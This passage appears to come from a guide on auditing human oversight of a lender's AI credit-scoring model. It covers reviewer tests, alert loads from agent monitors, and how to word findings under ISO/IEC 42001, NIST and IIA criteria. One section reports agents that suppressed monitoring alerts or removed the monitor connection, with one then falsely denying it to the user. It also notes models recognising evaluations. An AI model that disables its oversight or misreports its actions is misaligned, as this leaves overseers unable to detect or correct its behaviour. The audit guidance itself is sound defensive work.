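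The result also depends heavily on which errors the auditor chooses. Almost anyone would notice an income with three zeros missing, so a set of such files would make the reviewers look excellent. It is better to copy the pattern of wrongful refusals that senior officers have found in past files, including the difficult ones. It is also better to spread the files out, because twenty in one day would raise the number of wrong recommendations from 40 to 60 and might make the reviewers suspicious.

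A low catch rate doesn't show why the reviewers missed the errors. They might defer to the score, or lack the skill or time to judge the file. To separate these causes, the auditor can take 40 more wrongful refusals from past files and show the reviewers a random 20 with the score and the other 20 without it, allowing the same time for each. If they approve 14 of the applications without a score but only five of those with one, the score is probably swaying them. If they approve about five in both groups, hiding the score wouldn't help, and the auditor should look at time and training.

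### Planting errors without harming anyone

The auditor must never plant an error in a real application. If the reviewer missed it, the lender would refuse a real person because of a test. The test files should describe invented applicants or be copies of old cases with the identifying details changed. The lender has to make sure that the files can't trigger letters, payments or credit checks. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep a list of them and remove each file once a reviewer has decided it.

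The 20 extra files still take about an hour of reviewing time away from real applicants over the four weeks. That small loss is acceptable for loans. In work where a few minutes' distraction could injure someone, such as monitoring patients' alarms, the auditor should use a simulation instead.

Keeping the test secret would give the lender the most realistic result, but reviewers who later discover it may stop trusting their managers. They may also start treating every odd file as a trick, which would disadvantage real applicants with unusual histories. It seems fairer to tell reviewers that some files over the next two months will be tests, without saying which ones. The warning will probably make them more careful, so the auditor should treat the catch rate as a favourable estimate.

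The lender should also consult staff representatives, check what employment and data protection law allows, and promise not to use the results for discipline. The numbers are too small to justify discipline. If one reviewer caught three of seven and the other two caught one each, chance could easily explain the difference. Punishing the reviewers would also be unjust if the problem is that managers assign too many files.

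### Reading the three results together

Each measure covers a weakness in the others, so the pattern is more informative than any one of them.

| Time per file | Recommendations changed | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | Few | Few | Reviewers are overloaded |
| Enough | Few | Few | They defer to the score or don't know its weaknesses |
| Enough | Few | Most | The model is rarely wrong |
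| Enough | Many | Few | They change recommendations for reasons unrelated to the errors |
| Too little | Many | Most | The planted errors may be too obvious, or the estimate of a careful review too long |

The lender fits the first row, but more time might not solve the problem, because overloaded reviewers may also defer to the score. The lender should therefore repeat the tests after reducing the workload.

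### When people can't review every action

These tests only work if a person can look at each decision. That isn't possible with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal. Suppose the lender buys an agent that takes 12,000 actions a day to collect missing documents, write to applicants and update their files. Checking each action for ten seconds would take more than 33 hours, but the three reviewers have 21 hours a day between them.

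Software usually does the first check, and people then deal with the alerts. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, often before their release.

Even a good monitor can produce more alerts than people can handle. Suppose 12 of the agent's 12,000 daily actions are improper, and the monitor flags ten of them along with 1% of the proper actions, or about 120. Only one alert in 13 would be real. At three minutes each, the 130 alerts would take one reviewer six and a half hours, nearly a full working day. The lender would have a third of its review team checking alerts instead of loan applications, and that reviewer would soon learn that most alerts are harmless.

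The auditor can test this person in the same way as the other reviewers, using alerts instead of files. The auditor can measure the time available, the share of alerts that lead to action, and the number of planted incidents the person recognises. The auditor also has to test the monitor, because nobody will review an action that it fails to flag.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An agent can also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent suppressed monitoring alerts, and another removed a connection to the monitoring system. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards in place but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

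OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is working to make monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

A day without alerts isn't evidence of a day without problems, because the monitor may have been off. The agent's own account is also poor evidence, for much the same reason that a language model's stated reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached an answer. The auditor should check whether the agent has permission to change the monitor or its logs, and compare those logs with records from systems the agent can't edit. The lender can also send the monitor a harmless test event every hour and have a separate system phone someone if no alert follows.

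The AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, which makes testing more difficult. Test awareness adds to the difficulty. In nearly all of the institute's test cases, a pre-release version of one leading model considered that its behaviour might be under evaluation.

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, just as the lender's reviewers might after hearing about planted files. The auditor can reasonably assume that this effect fades in people as they get used to the idea, but it isn't clear that it fades in an agent. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than a clean record from real use, provided the lender can show that the monitor was working at the time. It makes sense to report the two separately.

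### What NIST has produced on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry-developed standards, encourage open-source protocols, and research agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned listening sessions on obstacles to adoption starting in April.

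This has produced discussion of the problems but no set of requirements that an auditor could use. The work on identity continues in a series of blog posts, the second of which is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Identity matters for oversight because a log that records only "system user" doesn't show whether a person or an agent changed an applicant's file.

A more useful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), came out in October. NIST wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and doesn't present it as a product of the Initiative. It contains ten voluntary practices for agents, which it calls "SI agents" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little human supervision, but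 the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

Several of the practices would make good audit criteria. Organisations should give an agent only the access its task requires, and prepare ways to block or stop the agent quickly. They should design security controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They should test those controls before relying on them, run drills, and validate and secure their monitors. Many of the practices cite items in NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, so the lender's IT auditors may already be testing some of them.

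NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The two OpenAI cases would probably qualify if they were significant enough, since nobody had told the agents to weaken the monitoring. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a fraudster hid instructions in a payslip and the lender's agent followed them, the lender would have a security incident but not a control incident. Staff would not have to report it under a policy that covered only control incidents.

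More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### Criteria that still apply

Most of the older criteria concern authority, records and whether controls work, so they don't depend on a person reading every action. The auditor could apply them to the lender's agent as follows.

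| Criterion | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A named person can stop the agent at any hour | NIST AI RMF, Manage 2.4 | Ask that person to stop it in a trial on a Saturday |
| The system keeps logs whenever the agent is in use | ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 | Compare a day's log with records from the systems the agent used |
| The lender checks that the monitor is effective | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.1 | Plant improper actions in a copy of the system and count the alerts |
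| The agent has only the access it needs and can't alter its monitor | NIST, NSA and CISA | Inspect permissions, then try a forbidden change in the copy |
| People have enough time to deal with the alerts | The lender's criterion on review times, adapted | Compare the number of alerts with the hours available |

An auditor can use the ISO/IEC rows to support a nonconformity only if the lender claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001. For the logs, the lender must also have included the logging control in its Statement of Applicability. The other rows become audit criteria once the lender accepts them.

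The lender's rule that a reviewer opens every borderline application still applies to loan decisions, but extending it to 12,000 agent actions would be pointless because staff could comply only by clicking through a list. The lender could instead require a person's approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or closing an application. If there are 60 of these a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviewers need six hours a day.

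An automated monitor can't fully replace the people the audit criteria require. A program that supervises another could pass the controllability tests in ISO/IEC TS 8200, but Article 26 of the AI Act will still require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people. The auditor should therefore ask who receives the monitor's alerts and how that person responded to the last ten.

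## Writing the finding: one set of facts under different criteria

The model wrongly recommended refusal in 20 planted test files, and the reviewers corrected only five. The criterion determines whether the lender's auditor should call this a nonconformity, an unmet outcome, a finding or a gap.

### The parts of a finding

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards define a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the criteria and the condition of the activity under review. Auditors commonly write a finding in five parts. Here is the internal audit version for the lender.

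| Part | What it covers | Wording for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should be the case | Reviewers catch at least 80% of the model's wrongful refusals in borderline cases. The board approved this threshold before the test. |
| Condition | What the auditor found | In a four-week test, reviewers caught 5 of 20 wrongful refusals (25%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 47%). |
| Cause | Why the two differ | Reviewers have about three minutes for a file that takes six. The lender did not reconsider staffing when the daily load rose from 150 files to 400. Reviewers may also defer to the score. |
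| Effect | What follows, or could follow | The lender estimates that the model wrongly recommends 20 borderline refusals a day. At the tested rate, 15 go through. The board tolerates four. |
| Recommendation | What to do about it | By 31 March 2027, the head of lending matches the number of files to the time a careful review takes, then repeats the test. |

The effect is an estimate. With the interval around the 25% rate, between about 11 and 18 wrongful refusals go through each day. Even 11 is far more than the board accepts, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact rate.

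The cause usually needs the most work. The IIA requires auditors to look for the root cause with management when possible, and suggests asking "why" several times. The reviewers missed errors because they had too little time. They had too little time because the lender widened the borderline range and nobody adjusted the staffing. Nobody adjusted it because no rule required it. An auditor who stopped at "the reviewers missed errors" would probably recommend more training, which wouldn't give the reviewers more time per file.

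Auditors must rank each finding by its significance, which they judge from the likelihood and impact of the risk. They can ask management for an action plan instead of writing a recommendation. The final report must name the people responsible for dealing with the findings and give planned dates. It must also acknowledge anything management has already done, such as the lender's new hold on unreviewed letters.

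The overall conclusion must cover whether the organisation's processes are effective, including those that work. For example:

> The rating is unsatisfactory. The lender's software now blocks refusal letters until a reviewer has recorded a decision, but the reviews do not keep wrongful refusals within the board's limit.

### Four versions of the same fact

To report a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor must identify a requirement that the lender has breached. Suppose the lender claims conformity and lists human review as a control in its Statement of Applicability.

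> The audit found a nonconformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, clause 8.1. The lender relies on human review to reduce the risk of wrongful refusals. Since the daily load rose from 150 files to 400, it has not monitored whether the review is effective. The evidence is the last test record, workload records and an interview with the head of lending.

This version of the finding omits the 25% catch rate because clause 8.1 doesn't set a rate. The lender breached the clause by not checking. If the lender had made an 80% catch rate a planned result in its management system, the auditor could also cite the low rate, because a certifier's criteria include the client's own defined processes.

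A certification auditor must also leave out the cause of a nonconformity and its solution, which the internal audit version includes. Under the rules reproduced by NABCB, the auditor may not suggest either, and the client has to analyse the cause itself. An auditor who can't identify a breached requirement may be able to record an "opportunity for improvement", but may not use that milder label for a real nonconformity.

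The NIST version can include the catch rate, provided the reader can see where the threshold came from.

> The lender has not met the outcome in Map 3.5 of NIST AI 100-1, version 1.0. It has defined and documented its human oversight but has not assessed it at the current workload. The criterion agreed for this audit also requires reviewers to meet the board's threshold of 80%, but they caught only 5 of 20 wrongful refusals (25%).

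The board, not NIST, set the 80% figure, and the auditor can't call falling short of a voluntary framework a violation. If the lender had neither adopted Map 3.5 nor accepted a criterion based on it, the auditor could only recommend the outcome as good practice.

In the internal audit version, the IIA's AI framework gives reasons to examine the reviewers, but the criterion is binding because the board approved it. It would be wrong to write "The lender fails to comply with the IIA framework", because the framework is guidance for auditors.

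The European draft supports the weakest claim.

> This note is for information and does not record a nonconformity. The draft standard prEN 18229-3:2026, published for comment on 7 August 2026, has clauses headed "Overload and conflict" (5.2.5), "Review of oversight assignments" (5.2.6) and "Testing for automation bias" (5.5.2). The lender has not reviewed its reviewers' assignments since their workload rose, and does not test the reviewers for automation bias. The draft is mainly for providers and may change.

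These clause numbers come from the table of contents published by DIN, so the auditor needs the full text before reporting a gap against a specific clause. Even then, the scoring company may be responsible for closing the gap. The lender could ask that company how it plans to address clause 5.4, which covers oversight measures left to deployers, before the AI Act's rules for credit scoring apply in December 2027.

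| Version | Why the criterion applies | What the auditor can report | What the auditor can't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The lender claims conformity | The lender breached a requirement to monitor its control | That three reviewers are too few, unless the lender set a staffing rule |
| NIST AI RMF | The lender adopted the outcome or accepted a criterion based on it | The lender hasn't achieved the outcome | A violation, or a failure to meet a NIST threshold |
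| Internal audit | The board approved the threshold | The cause, the effect on applicants and a remedy | A breach of the IIA framework |
| prEN 18229-3 | It doesn't bind the lender | A subject on which the lender may need to prepare | A nonconformity or a breach of the AI Act |

The internal audit version is the most useful to the lender's board because it connects the missed errors to the workload and the number of people affected. The ISO/IEC version is narrower but harder to dismiss, because the head of lending can dispute whether 20 test files are enough but not whether the lender tested its reviewers after their workload rose.

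If the head of lending disputes the internal audit finding, the IIA requires a process in which both sides can explain their positions and seek a resolution. If they still disagree, the auditor can attach a statement from each side to the report. The auditor shouldn't soften the condition to get agreement, because the result is five out of 20 whatever management thinks of the threshold.

### Information the vendor withholds

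The auditor can treat the 12 elements that the vendor withholds in the same way. The examples below mostly concern the error rates for people with short credit histories.

| Version | Possible wording | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.2 | "The lender determined that reviewers need error rates but has not provided them." | The lender must have put error rates on its own list of what users need |
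| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.10.3 | "The lender has no process for checking that suppliers' AI fits its own approach to responsible use." | The missing process is the breach, not the vendor's refusal |
| NIST AI RMF, Map 2.2 | "The documents do not describe the model's limits in enough detail to help reviewers decide." | The lender must have adopted the outcome |
| Internal audit | "The contract gives the lender no right to information that its reviewers need." | The auditor must have read the contract and agreed a criterion on supplier information |
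| prEN 18229-3 | "The draft has clauses on interpreting outputs (5.6.1) and instructions for use (6.1). The lender should ask what the vendor plans to supply." | This is a question for the vendor, not a failure by the lender |

The ISO/IEC rows apply only if the lender's Statement of Applicability includes those controls. Even then, the supplier control may not achieve much. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as light on detail and not prescriptive. So the lender could probably conform with a short supplier questionnaire, even if the vendor left half the answers blank.

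These findings are all against the lender, not the vendor, because the lender is the organisation under audit. The recommendation should therefore be something the lender can do, such as making the error rates a condition of renewing the contract.

### Reporting a limit on the audit's scope

Missing information can also create what the IIA calls a scope limitation, a condition such as restricted access to data that stops auditors from doing the work they planned. The missing error rates are mainly a problem for the reviewers, but the missing list of facts that affect the score also makes it hard for the auditor to check whether refusal letters include all the main reasons.

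The auditor first discusses the limit with management and tries to resolve it. If they can't, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. The IIA's *Engagement Planning Objectives and Scope* (2026), a practice guide, has a separate section on this step. The final report must explain the limit, and the auditor must decide whether the missing evidence is also a finding. The lender's report might read:

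> We report a scope limitation. On 9 November we asked the vendor which facts affect the score and which counted most in the 60 refusals we sampled. The vendor declined to answer on 20 November, citing trade secrets. Management could not obtain the information either, and we informed the board on 1 December. A specialist tested the stated reason in the 51 letters where the model could have used it, but we could not establish whether those letters left out other main reasons. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether those letters are complete.

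A sentence such as "some vendor information was unavailable" would leave out most of this. Readers need to know what the auditor requested, what the auditor did instead and which question remains unanswered. They also need to understand that "no conclusion" doesn't mean "no problem found".

If a certifier decides before the audit that it can't adequately examine the management system without the confidential material, it must tell the client that the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. Internal auditors will more often continue with the other questions and report what they couldn't examine.

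The lender can also limit the audit. Suppose the audit committee cuts the 33-day plan and leaves time to test only letters to applicants with short credit histories. The IIA advises auditors to consider whether requests to exclude items or shorten the work amount to a scope limitation. If the committee chose a narrower question, describing the scope accurately may be enough. If the auditor still has to give a conclusion on all letters, the cut is a scope limitation and belongs in the report.

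### Wording a limited-assurance conclusion

Suppose the lender repairs its letter tool, and the auditor tests 60 new letters in 2027 without finding a wrong reason.

> This finding gives limited assurance. We tested the main reason given in 60 refusal letters sent in June 2027 and interviewed the manager responsible for them. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the letters gave main reasons unrelated to the score. In our judgement, the control over these reasons was working in June. We did not test refusals by reviewers, and our sample was too small to rule out occasional errors.

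The third sentence uses the cautious form usual in limited assurance. The fourth is there because the IIA requires internal auditors to give their judgement on effectiveness, and "nothing came to our attention" probably isn't enough by itself. The last sentence matters because, even with no errors in 60 letters, the 95% Wilson interval runs up to about 6%, or 360 wrong letters in a month with 6,000.

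The auditor can't use this wording for the original sample, in which nine letters gave a main reason that the model couldn't have used. A better conclusion would be:

> The control over reasons in refusal letters was not effective. Nine of the 60 letters gave a main reason based on information the lender never sends to the scoring company. Our assurance about the other 51 is limited, because we could not fully establish how the model reached the scores behind them.

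The conclusion is limited only for the letters that might be right, so calling all of it "limited" would understate how certain the auditor is about the nine letters.

### Common errors

| Wording to avoid | What is wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The lender complies with the NIST AI RMF." | The framework is guidance, and organisations select from it | "The lender has adopted 20 outcomes from version 1.0. We tested six, and it meets four." |
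| "The lender falls short of prEN 18229-1 on human oversight." | The current draft of Part 1 covers only logging | "Draft prEN 18229-3:2026 has a clause on reviewing oversight assignments." |
| "The vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so its scores are reliable." | The certificate covers the management system | "The vendor's management system is certified. We tested the scores separately." |
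| "Oversight is inadequate under ISO, NIST and EU rules." | Nobody can tell which criterion the lender failed | "The lender does not conform to clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. It also falls short of Map 3.5." |

An auditor can mistakenly cite guidance as a requirement by getting a single letter wrong. In ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can report a nonconformity with control A.9.3, if the lender has included it, but not with B.9.3, which is only guidance.

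Superseded versions are easy to cite by accident because old catalogue pages stay online. One such page, from Serbia's standards body ISS, still lists human oversight in Part 1 of the European draft. A newer edition can also have the same text as the old one. A report that criticised the lender for using "the old 2023 version" of ISO/IEC 42001 would be wrong, because the 2026 European edition is identical in text.

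If the vendor itself advertises its model as certified, the auditor can correct the claim in the report and also tell the certifier. NABCB's checklist requires certifiers to act on misleading references to certification, for example by suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

A report can use several criteria if each finding identifies its own. Since the 2024 revision, the IIA's Standards have required internal auditors who also use another body's requirements to cite them, as appropriate. The old version only allowed auditors to cite them, according to the IIA's mapping. The lender's auditor could describe the test result once and list each criterion below it with its own verdict. The board would then see that the errors the reviewers missed are one problem, even if they appear under three headings.
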